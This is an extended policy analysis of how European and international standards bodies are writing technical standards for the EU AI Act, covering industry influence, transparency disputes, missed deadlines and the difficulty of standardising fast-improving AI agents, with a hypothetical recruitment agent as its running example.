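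ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider consequences for individuals and societies, and a conscientious company could use it to protect applicants well. But each organisation sets its own objectives and criteria for acceptable risk, and chooses its own controls (the specific measures against risks). An annex lists 38 controls, and a company may leave some out if it justifies the omission.

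In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls this choice a problem for a harmonised standard, which may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider. In the European replacement, "quality" means compliance with the Act's obligations for providers. The enquiry draft still included notes for companies that already use the older standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and annexes that map the two structures onto each other.

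ISO/IEC 42001 differs from its European counterpart in purpose rather than quality. A company can comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 and still break the AI Act.

### Should Europe build on international standards?

Trade is the main argument for doing so. A provider that sells the recruitment agent in Singapore, Canada and Germany would rather keep one set of records and pay for one audit than three. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also expects governments and standards bodies to start from relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aims. Small companies probably gain most from a single standard, because the cost of a second compliance system does not shrink with the size of the firm. Most of the leading AI models are built outside Europe, and SC 42 can draw on engineers from the countries that build them.

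However, the AI Act protects rights that the EU has defined for itself, and SC 42's members have no duty to protect them. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists 25 participating members as attending its May 2026 plenary, ten of them from EU countries. If votes in SC 42 divided in the same way, the EU countries could together block a draft, because ten negative votes out of 25 exceed a quarter, but they would need outside support to pass one. They would often have to choose between a weak text and none. Relying on SC 42 also makes European deadlines depend on an international timetable. In Smith's summary, the Commission holds that JTC 21 should consider international standards that are consistent with EU values and fundamental rights.

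There is a better argument for dividing the work by subject, as JTC 21 already does to some extent. Nannini and colleagues list international texts on logging, language processing and performance measurement among the supporting standards for the Act, while JTC 21 drafts its own standards on risk, quality management and cybersecurity. Countries can share a format for recording an agent's actions, but how many wrongful rejections are acceptable is partly a political decision, and there is little reason to expect 35 countries to agree on it.

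The weakness of this division is that limits and test methods depend on each other. If SC 42 standardises tests that score single answers, a European committee cannot easily use them to set a limit on the harm an agent does over 50 steps.

### Force without a law

Outside a legal system like the EU's, an SC 42 standard gains force when somebody with bargaining power or public authority demands it.

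A customer can make a standard binding by contract. The employer in the recruitment example could require its supplier to maintain an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, and then end the contract or claim damages if the supplier lets it lapse. Large buyers can impose such a clause on hundreds of suppliers, which may do more to spread a standard than a law with few inspectors. The employer could also require the supplier to pass a test from ISO/IEC 42119 and set the pass mark itself, which would add the outcome requirement that the standard lacks. Many employers don't have the technical knowledge to do this, so asking for a certificate is easier.

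Public buyers have similar power but less freedom. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, participating governments are to base technical specifications on international standards where these exist. In the EU, a public buyer that specifies a standard generally must also accept an equivalent solution.

Certification lets customers check a company's claim. An independent auditor examines the management system, usually returns every year and renews the certificate after three. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these auditors, and national accreditation bodies check their competence. VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing* mentions that Singapore has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001. However, the certificate covers how the organisation works, not any particular product. The software company could replace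 the model inside its recruitment agent, give the agent three new tools and double its error rate without automatically losing the certificate, provided the company followed its own procedure for making changes.

Legislators can also refer to a standard without making it compulsory. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, before later changes, named ISO/IEC 42001 among the benchmarks for judging whether a deployer's risk management was reasonable. Such a reference gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, because doing so offers them a defence. It also brings the standard's limits into the law, since a deployer could point to good procedures even where the agent had performed badly.

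## Who writes the standards, and how much does industry shape them?

Most people who want to help write a standard for the AI Act have to join through a national standards body, which takes time, money and usually an employer willing to provide both. Companies are therefore well represented in JTC 21, and probably even better represented in SC 42. Their influence there is much harder to establish, because outsiders cannot read the minutes or the working drafts.

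### Who may speak and who may vote

A software company with offices in Berlin, Paris and Dublin can join the German, French and Irish standards bodies and send an expert to each one's AI committee. These committees decide how their countries vote on European drafts. The national bodies also appoint the experts who write the drafts in JTC 21's working groups, where people speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach a consensus. The company can therefore influence both the drafting of a standard and the national votes on it.

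Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), a Corporate Europe Observatory investigation that draws on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. One interviewee, who worked for a non-profit, said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that could otherwise hardly afford to take part. They may comment on drafts and negotiate in the working groups, but they have no vote. The European Commission described their roles in its reply to the European Ombudsman. The amounts are yearly averages for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part:

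- ANEC, for consumers (€1.37 million), has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups.
- Small Business Standards, or SBS (€1.65 million), leads Working Group 2, which produced EN 18286.
- The European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC (€366,000), leads the Task Group Inclusiveness and takes part in several working groups.
- ECOS, for the environment (€833,000), seems mainly to monitor the work on AI.

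SBS's position shows that an organisation can have influence without a vote, because the convenor, who leads a working group, judges when the group has reached consensus. Some organisations outside the four also take part, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies.

### How many experts come from industry?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory estimated the membership by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from sources such as conference biographies. By January 2025 it had found 143 people.

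| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list, Amazon had two and Google at least one. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, but most of those companies had only one representative.

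The list is incomplete and relies mostly on what people wrote about themselves, and the campaigners could not confirm every membership. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act gain more from advertising a seat on the committee than civil servants do, so the study may overstate the share of consultants. The campaigners, however, saw no reason to think that some groups were more likely than others to report their membership.

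In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

The new figure came from a spring 2025 survey by the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness. Of 195 eligible participants, 146 answered, and the task group cautions that they may not be representative. If 74 of the 146, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry, the share of outsiders among all 195 could range from 38%, if all 49 who did not answer worked in industry, to 63%, if none did.

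Much the same committee could even have produced both counts. Corporations employed only 38% of the people on the campaigners' list, so if the consultants had called themselves independent, a survey of the same people would have shown a majority from outside industry. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly who pays them, so outsiders cannot tell how to count them.

Civil society is weaker in the national committees that decide the votes. It made up about 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one, which still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit. Industry held more than half the seats in both, and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. A head of delegation has to present the position agreed at home, but can choose how forcefully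 to argue for it.

Headcounts also don't show how unevenly members share the work. An officer of one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to let small groups of already active experts finish six delayed drafts. The CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness reported that this worried some other members.

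### The imbalance in SC 42

No comparable recent figures seem to exist for SC 42, so Corporate Europe Observatory relied on a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations 3%. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups.

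People who knew both committees said SC 42 was made up almost entirely of large technology companies. That is probably an exaggeration, since Singapore has proposed one of SC 42's testing standards, based on a government toolkit. But the organisations that the EU funds have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC committees, and a former consumer representative estimated that taking part would double the resources they need.

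None of the contributors to the newsletter of the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness could attend SC 42's plenary in Sydney in October 2025. The Task Group learned from the meeting documents about planned amendments that would add agentic AI terms to the basic AI vocabulary. European trade unions and consumer groups may therefore have little say in the international definition of an agent, even though JTC 21 shares responsibility for the vocabulary.

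### What did the participants change?

The best-documented dispute over industry influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. An expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that large American technology companies had pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard on quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

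Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the law. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, agreed on the record that the standard dealt with organisations while the Act dealt with products. According to the anonymous expert, the committee decided to go through the standard line by line and follow it only where it fitted.

If the companies wanted ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act standard, they did not succeed. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that delay was the aim, though nobody produced a document proving it. CEN and CENELEC have since put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry for adoption as an ordinary European standard, which would give no presumption of conformity.

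In a related dispute over the definition of risk, the same anonymous expert said that ISO's definition would have allowed companies to weigh people's rights against profit. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the Commission was amending its request partly to fix this problem. The critics of ISO's definition got what they wanted mainly because the Commission could point to the definition in the Act.

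Consumer and union organisations describe their achievements in more general terms. CEN-CENELEC says that ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability, but does not name any clause that changed as a result. ANEC has also published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights.

ETUC's most visible results concern openness. Together with SBS, it started the Task Group Inclusiveness in January 2023, which later published the newsletter, with about 500 subscribers, and conducted the survey of members. Civil society experts also told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in working-group debates. They may well be right, but confidentiality prevents them from showing the drafts from before and after their input.

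There is better evidence of how companies could influence the standards than of what they obtained. JTC 21 often starts from international texts, and six of the seven editors the campaigners could identify for those texts worked for companies. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for years, said that companies submit their internal policies as raw material for a draft. A company has less to change if the standard stays close to its policy. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, saw experts from the same company, representing different countries, defend each other's comments.

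These accounts make corporate influence credible, but none traces a sentence in a finished standard to a company's proposal. Successful lobbying would also be harder to detect than failed lobbying. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 became public partly because the Commission took a position on it. If a company persuaded a working group to change one "shall" to "should", turning a requirement into a recommendation, outsiders would probably never find out.

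### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to introduce rules for JTC 21 similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise it on new laws. It also asked for a better balance of interests and a requirement that consultants name their clients.

A request to the European Commission for documents was already under way, but it was unsuccessful. In August the Commission answered that it did not receive JTC 21's minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the committee's experts worked for. Yet the Commission told the Ombudsman that several of its officials had access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' internal platform, and in January 2025 it had explained that the minutes were stored there. So the Commission can apparently read the minutes,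 but does not consider itself to hold them. Its answer about affiliations is more convincing, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, she asked to inspect the Commission's documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission sent its detailed reply on 12 February 2026 and refused to apply the rules for expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, along with their technical knowledge.

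That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but it doesn't explain why affiliations should stay secret, since an engineer can disclose an employer and still take part. The Commission's only reply on disclosure was that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied on this point. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court of Justice had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about how the Commission could legally demand more openness from the standards bodies.

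Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. The Commission was also working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of non-binding suggestions.

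The European Ombudsman cleared the Commission of the central charge, maladministration, but supported its critics' call for more openness. The Ombudsman announced the decision two days later under a title that mentioned only the request for more transparency, so a reader of the headline could easily conclude that the Commission had lost. The decision concerned only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21 remains an open question.

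### Should private bodies decide what is acceptable?

Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell have pointed out that, with the AI Act, companies will for the first time use such standards to show that they respect fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Gornet and Maxwell still see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

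A committee might have to decide how far the recruitment agent's rate of wrongful rejections may differ between men and women. Engineers can measure the difference, but they can't determine by measurement how large a difference is acceptable. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC objects to leaving such decisions to private organisations whose members have a financial interest in the answer.

The Commission replies that standards need people with technical expertise, many of whom work in industry, and that companies are the main users of the finished texts. This justifies giving companies a large role in designing tests, but not special authority over the limits. A company's engineers may know best how to record each rejection an agent sends, but applicants have at least as much right to a say in how many wrongful rejections are tolerable.

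Defenders of the system can also point to consensus and national votes. Consensus allows a few determined experts to delay a weak text, but it also allows a company to delay a strict one. Agreement can also appear broader than it is. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager. The national votes are more than a formality, since the first draft of EN 18286 failed. But in the three national committees for which the group gives figures, industry holds more than half of the seats.

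The Commission's review before citation is a stronger safeguard. Officials have already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 and found faults in the other drafts. The Commission also avoids a conflict of interest by using its own staff, because Ernst & Young, the consultancy that assessed standards in other fields, has people in JTC 21. But if a draft allowed an agent to reject 5% of qualified applicants and critics wanted 2%, the Act's general wording would give officials little basis for choosing between the two figures.

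The fuller text of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, which the European Commission supplied, forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes. They may still name a person who agrees. Critics sometimes overstate the confidentiality rules, as the campaigners did when they quoted the ban without these limits. The rule can help people speak frankly. A separate rule, which keeps working documents within the cooperating organisations, does more to prevent outside scrutiny.

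The Commission answers that anyone interested can join a national standards body and see the documents. For a company, the membership fee is a minor expense. An association of job applicants would have to pay it too, find an expert and keep that person working on the subject for years. The price of a finished standard has been a smaller obstacle since the Court's ruling on free access.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes more public control over the content of the standards. The Commission could write common specifications on safety and fundamental rights where the standards are inadequate, and a public benchmarking institute could address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. For instance, the benchmarking institute could set the limit for wrongful rejections while JTC 21 wrote the method for measuring them. That would make better use of the engineers'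 knowledge without asking them to settle a political question, but the institute would need enough experts of its own to notice when a method favoured a particular product.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new general regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The proposal aims to speed up standardisation and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Adach (2026) welcomed it in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* on behalf of OpenForum Europe, an organisation that promotes open technology. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the regulation, so it will probably come too late to change who writes the current AI drafts.

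### Do the developers of frontier agents take part?

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had employees on the campaigners' list of JTC 21 members. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop two of the strongest families of models for agents, do not appear in the study. This is only weak evidence that they were absent, because the list was incomplete and is now almost two years old, and a consultant could have represented either company without saying so. The presence of a Google employee also does not mean that anyone from the teams that build its agents took part.

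Developers of large models could also pursue their interests through a separate code of practice, which the AI Act uses for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that these developers were to discuss the code with its chairs in dedicated workshops. The standards for high-risk systems matter more directly to companies like the provider of the recruitment agent, which may buy access to a model and add the instructions, tools and applicant database.

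But the provider depends on what the model's developer knows. The provider can observe that its agent sometimes emails the wrong candidate, while the developer can better explain why and predict whether the next version of the model will do the same. Without the developer's knowledge, JTC 21 could write a test that a new model makes obsolete within months, or demand evidence that only the developer can supply.

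Developers who took part could serve their own interests by favouring tests that their models already pass, or wording that leaves the provider responsible for every failure. Their participation would probably still improve the technical quality of the standards. But with affiliations and drafts confidential, outsiders could not check which of the developers' proposals helped assessors and which mainly helped the developers.

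## Can standards be written fast enough for AI agents?

The European Commission cited the first AI Act standard about 41 months after it first asked for one. That is faster than the average harmonised standard, which takes 6.1 years from request to citation, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026). But AI agents changed more in those 41 months than most regulated products do in six years, and the standards for testing how an agent behaves are still unfinished.

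### Missed deadlines

Before the EU had agreed on the law, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022) proposed that CEN and CENELEC finish all ten subjects by 31 January 2025. The formal request of May 2023 moved the deadline to April 2025, and the replacement request moved it to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both the April and August dates, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, with later updates). In October 2025 they announced a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026.

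They are missing that target too, for every subject except quality management. In late 2025 JTC 21 presented a new schedule with strict time limits for settling comments. The table compares the plans reported by the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness with what happened later.

| Subject | Plan in late 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Enquiry closes in January 2026 | Draft failed the vote; revised standard published in July 2026 |
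| Logging, transparency, human oversight | Enquiry opens on 23 January 2026 | Logging reached enquiry in spring; JTC 21 split off the other two |
| Accuracy, robustness | Enquiry opens on 11 February 2026 | Two new projects began in August 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry opens by February 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Comments settled by the end of January 2026 | Still in development in July 2026 |

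The date for logging comes from Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Smith also reports that SC 42's own logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, so it is the most likely to appear before the end of the year. In October, the European Parliament listed all the requested standards except EN 18286 as still in development. The enquiry on EN 18286 lasted three months, so a draft whose enquiry is still open in December has almost no chance of becoming a standard in 2026.

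The next deadline is 2 December 2027, when the duties for uses such as recruitment begin. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by the deadline, and providers would still have no time to adapt their products before the duties began. A draft that passes its first vote could move faster, but the accuracy and robustness projects are only four months old.

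### Why the work is late

For the first 14 months, JTC 21 was writing standards for a law that was not yet final. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, nine months before the April 2025 deadline. The Commission had noted in its 2022 draft that it might have to amend the request once legislators had adopted the Act, but it did not do so until June 2025.

Handling comments also takes a lot of time. The risk management draft drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration. Even at five minutes each, a working group would need 33 hours of meetings for one round on that draft. The quality management enquiry then drew three times as many comments.

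Disputes over fundamental rights also took time, and a related dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Working with ISO and IEC could have saved JTC 21 some drafting, but ETUC reported in September 2024 that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with them. This was probably the right decision because ISO/IEC 42001 fitted the Act so badly, but it left a small group of Europeans to write more of the text themselves.

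Most of the people who write these standards are volunteers, or employees whose companies lend their time. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's 2024 slides, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, include the question of how to write solid standards in two years instead of three to five. They also include requests for "People who can write (!)" and for people who can build consensus. In December 2025 the newsletter still included a call for more contributions to the standard on datasets.

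Public money covers a small part of the work. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions grants to CEN and CENELEC, and a fellowship programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all digital standards. That is about €7,800 per expert, enough for travel and a few weeks of work but not for years of editing a draft. Portail Qualité counted 35 JTC 21 projects under development in July 2026, including several that were unrelated to the Commission's request, such as guidance on training staff in AI ethics.

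At JTC 21's meeting in November 2025, Commission representatives attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The appeals for writers support that explanation, but it omits the Commission's own role in the delays. The Commission requested the standards before the law was finished, and its review of the cybersecurity draft led to a comprehensive rewrite. The rewrite may have saved time overall, because the Commission could otherwise have refused to cite the finished standard.

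### The fast track of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays with exceptional measures. On 30 September 2025, their technical boards stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, they added small drafting groups for six late drafts and the option of publishing a standard without a second vote.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that some of the committee's experts objected. They argued that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the "core principle of consensus", and warned that the faster process could seriously harm standardisation. The affected drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects where experts disagree most about what the law requires.

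In reply, CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. The working groups would still see each draft and could make final comments, and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. The chair of JTC 21 also wrote an implementation plan that took the objections into account, according to the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness.

The small groups seem the easier measure to defend. One national officer had estimated that at most five people were writing the standards anyway, so the decision partly made existing practice official. Still, a working group that receives a nearly finished text has less influence than one that negotiates each clause. The small groups also need members with enough free time to draft quickly, and large companies can spare such people more easily than trade unions can.

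Without a second vote, JTC 21 publishes any draft that passes its enquiry and leaves comments for the next version. A national body that supports a draft but finds a serious error in it can therefore get the error corrected before publication only by voting against the whole text. Providers could also build their procedures around a first edition that the committee is already revising.

EN 18286 shows why the enquiry comments matter. Its working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, but the national bodies then failed to approve it. If they had narrowly approved it, more than a thousand comments would not have been addressed until a second edition.

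So far, the shortcut has not produced any of the requested standards. EN 18286 could not use it, and most of the other drafts were held up before the enquiry, where dropping a later vote saves no time.

The pause on new projects could matter most for AI agents. It helps JTC 21 finish overdue work, but it also keeps the committee from taking up this newest kind of system. The pause lasts until JTC 21 has completed the enquiries on the requested standards and settled the comments, so it is probably still in force. Anyone proposing a separate standard for agents would have to show that it was directly linked to the Commission's request, which does not mention them.

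### Moving the law's dates

Legislators could change the law's timetable if the standards could not meet it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the member states instead fixed new dates in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

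Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the standards than the Commission's idea would have. If the duties had begun only when the standards were ready, a company that disliked the duties would have gained from every month of delay in a committee where its own employees sat. With fixed dates, a late standard mainly hurts providers, who must comply without it. The disadvantage is that the duties will start even if JTC 21 never agrees on how to measure an agent's robustness.

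Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, which is a separate debate. But the point about time holds even for supporters of the Act, because a postponement does not supply the missing test methods or the people to write them.

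### Six years to four

The Commission estimates that its October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, EUbusiness reports. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and clarify the role of common specifications, the Commission's own fallback rules. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. The Commission could also use technical specifications from outside the European system more often, and companies could use interim documents to support claims of conformity before the full standard exists.

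The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants an expert centre to give strategic direction. Adach says one reason for the reform is poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

A four-year average would not be an improvement for AI. EN 18286 took about three years and five months under the old rules. The Commission may well cite some of the remaining standards after May 2027, which is four years from the first request. But the problems with those standards were a changing law and too few writers, which a deadline alone does not solve. CEN and CENELEC have had clear deadlines since 2023.

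Some time could be saved outside the committees. Drafting took CEN and CENELEC 3.1 years on average for standards they developed themselves, about half of the 6.1-year total. According to a follow-up note from CEN-CENELEC to members of the European Parliament, it took another 1.2 years to get from publication to citation, of which the Commission accounted for 0.9. The Commission had reduced its share to 0.7 years in 2026, and EN 18286 went from publication to citation in eleven weeks.

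Interim documents could help more with agents. JTC 21 might agree on how to record an agent's actions a year before it agrees on how many mistakes the agent may make, and a provider could use the recording rules while the committee argued over the error limit. But a provisional text written in a hurry by the few people available could become the de facto standard because companies have already built their products around it.

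A faster process could easily make it even harder for small firms to be represented, since a firm with ten employees can't send one of them to a meeting every week. In December 2026, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, written with two other business associations, welcomed the aims of the reform but called for stronger representation of small firms.

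### How far do agents move in 41 months?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. That length was about five minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two months before the Commission's first request. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Developers have released stronger models since.

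If this length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(41/d) over 41 months. METR's first study, in March 2025, found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

- With d = 7, the factor is 2^5.86, or about 58. Five minutes become almost five hours.
- With d = 4.3, the factor is 2^9.53, or about 740. Five minutes become about 62 hours.

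The slower rate is clearly too low for this period, since the February 2026 estimate is already well above five hours. The faster rate may be too high, and a small change in d changes the result greatly. Either way, an expert who joined JTC 21 to discuss chatbots that answered single questions ended up writing rules for systems that could work unattended for hours.

The Commission's reform would not close such a gap. At the slower rate, tasks become about 1,250 times longer in six years and still about 116 times longer in four.

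These factors overstate the problem in one respect, because drafters can update a text long after the request arrives. JTC 21 was still revising EN 18286 in the spring of 2026. Even counting from the start of the standard's enquiry, growth until citation was still about threefold at the slower rate and sixfold at the faster one.

But the gap keeps growing after citation. If a standard then stays unchanged for three years, tasks become 35 times longer at the slower rate and about 330 times longer at the faster one. Revising the finished standard quickly would therefore matter more than drafting it a few months faster.

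Many useful requirements do not depend on how capable an agent is. For example, a standard can require a recruitment agent to record every email it sends, open only the applicant files for the current vacancy, and get a recruiter's approval for each rejection. These rules make as much sense for an agent that works for five minutes as for one that works for five days. METR measures the length of software tasks that agents can complete with a 50% success rate. That measure does not show how often a recruitment agent treats applicants unfairly, which could rise, fall or stay the same as task length grows.

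Requirements that depend on a particular level of ability become outdated much faster. Suppose a committee in 2023 had required an agent to complete 20 office tasks of ten minutes each without a serious error. By 2026 almost any commercial agent might pass, and the test would not detect errors that build up over a day's work. A list of known attacks would become outdated in a similar way.

Some rules fall between these two groups. A rule requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection would remain clear and testable with a more capable agent. But if that agent handled 4,000 applications instead of 400, the recruiter would have ten times as many decisions to approve, and the rule would give weaker protection.

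### Faster routes

Governments and companies have begun their own work on agent standards without waiting for JTC 21. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American influence in international committees, encourages open protocols, and funds research on the security and identity of agents. NIST also invited comments on agent security and on a paper about how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions.

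NIST can move faster than JTC 21 because its own staff write its guidance and need no votes from national bodies, but that guidance is voluntary and has no legal effect under the AI Act. The initiative began with consultations and research, so it did not give assessors a pass-or-fail test for agents. But NIST has the laboratories and staff to develop such tests, and committees in Europe or SC 42 could later adopt them.

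Industry protocols develop even faster. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data, in November 2024, and its maintainers published three revised versions within about a year. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects to the foundation. So companies missing from the campaigners' list of JTC 21 members are writing shared rules for agents elsewhere.

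Compliance with a protocol can be very easy to test. When the recruitment agent requests a free hour from the calendar, a program can check in milliseconds whether the request follows the agreed format. But the agent could also reject the best candidate in a perfectly formatted message, because the protocol standardises how the agent communicates with its tools, not which messages it should send.

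The foundation, or AAIF, acknowledges that following an open specification does not automatically prove legal compliance, but argues that shared formats can spare companies duplicate work and give auditors consistent records, even after a company changes its supplier. It has a working group on governance and regulation, and its September 2026 conference programme included a session on testing a running agent for governance properties and mapping the checks to the AI Act. If such checks work, they could provide some of the test methods that JTC 21 lacks.

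| Route | Speed | Authority | Testability for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised European standard | About 41 months for the first | Presumption of conformity once cited | Unsettled, since the drafts on accuracy and robustness are unfinished |
| NIST initiative | Months for consultations and guidance | Voluntary, but influential with buyers and other committees | No tests at launch, though NIST could develop them |
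| Protocols under AAIF | Several versions a year | Adoption by companies, sometimes through contracts | High for message formats, low for conduct |
| Interim documents under the EU reform | Earlier than a full standard | Could support a claim of conformity if legislators agree | Depends on the text |

The faster routes save time partly by leaving out the people whom a public standard should protect. Job applicants, for example, have no vote in a software project, and the companies that write a protocol can change it to suit their products. These problems matter little for message formats, so the EU could adopt industry's formats and use a public process to set limits on wrongful rejections. The Commission's proposal to use more outside specifications would make it easier to divide the work this way.

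### Building a standard to last

A committee can separate the parts of a standard that should last from those that will become outdated. The main text might require an AI recruitment agent's rate of wrongful rejections, measured by a stated statistical method, to stay below a limit. The committee would put the test applications, the types of attack and the number of steps in each test in an annex, which it would revise every six months. Providers would keep the same procedures when the tests changed.

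JTC 21 has already separated some material in a similar way. It set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks to finish the risk management standard sooner, and planned to resume the catalogue as a separate project in 2026. Portail Qualité lists what appears to be the result, a technical report with a checklist of AI risks. JTC 21 could add new risks from agents to such a report without reopening the standard, although a technical report cannot impose requirements.

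The main obstacle to frequent revision is legal. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new annex that changed the tests would need a new assessment and citation. This takes the Commission 0.7 years on average (more than eight months), so if the committee replaced the annex every six months, each version would be out of date before it gained legal effect. Even if the process took only eleven weeks, as it did for EN 18286, each version would have no legal effect for almost half of its six months.

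The committee could avoid this by standardising how tests are produced instead of the tests themselves. The cited text would set rules for the independent laboratory that collects fresh applications, and state when a provider must test again. AAIF advises companies to review an agent's risk classification whenever they change its purpose, data access or tools. A standard could require a new test after similar changes or a change of model. The laboratory could then replace its material every month without asking the Commission for a new citation.

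This solution would give the laboratory considerable power, because a slightly harder set of applications could keep a product off the market. The laboratory would have to publish old test sets, explain how it compares their difficulty and let providers appeal. The Commission would also have to accept that a standard can be precise enough to cite even if it leaves the choice of test material to someone else. The Commission's checklist rules out arbitrary choices, so the method for choosing the material would have to leave the laboratory little discretion.

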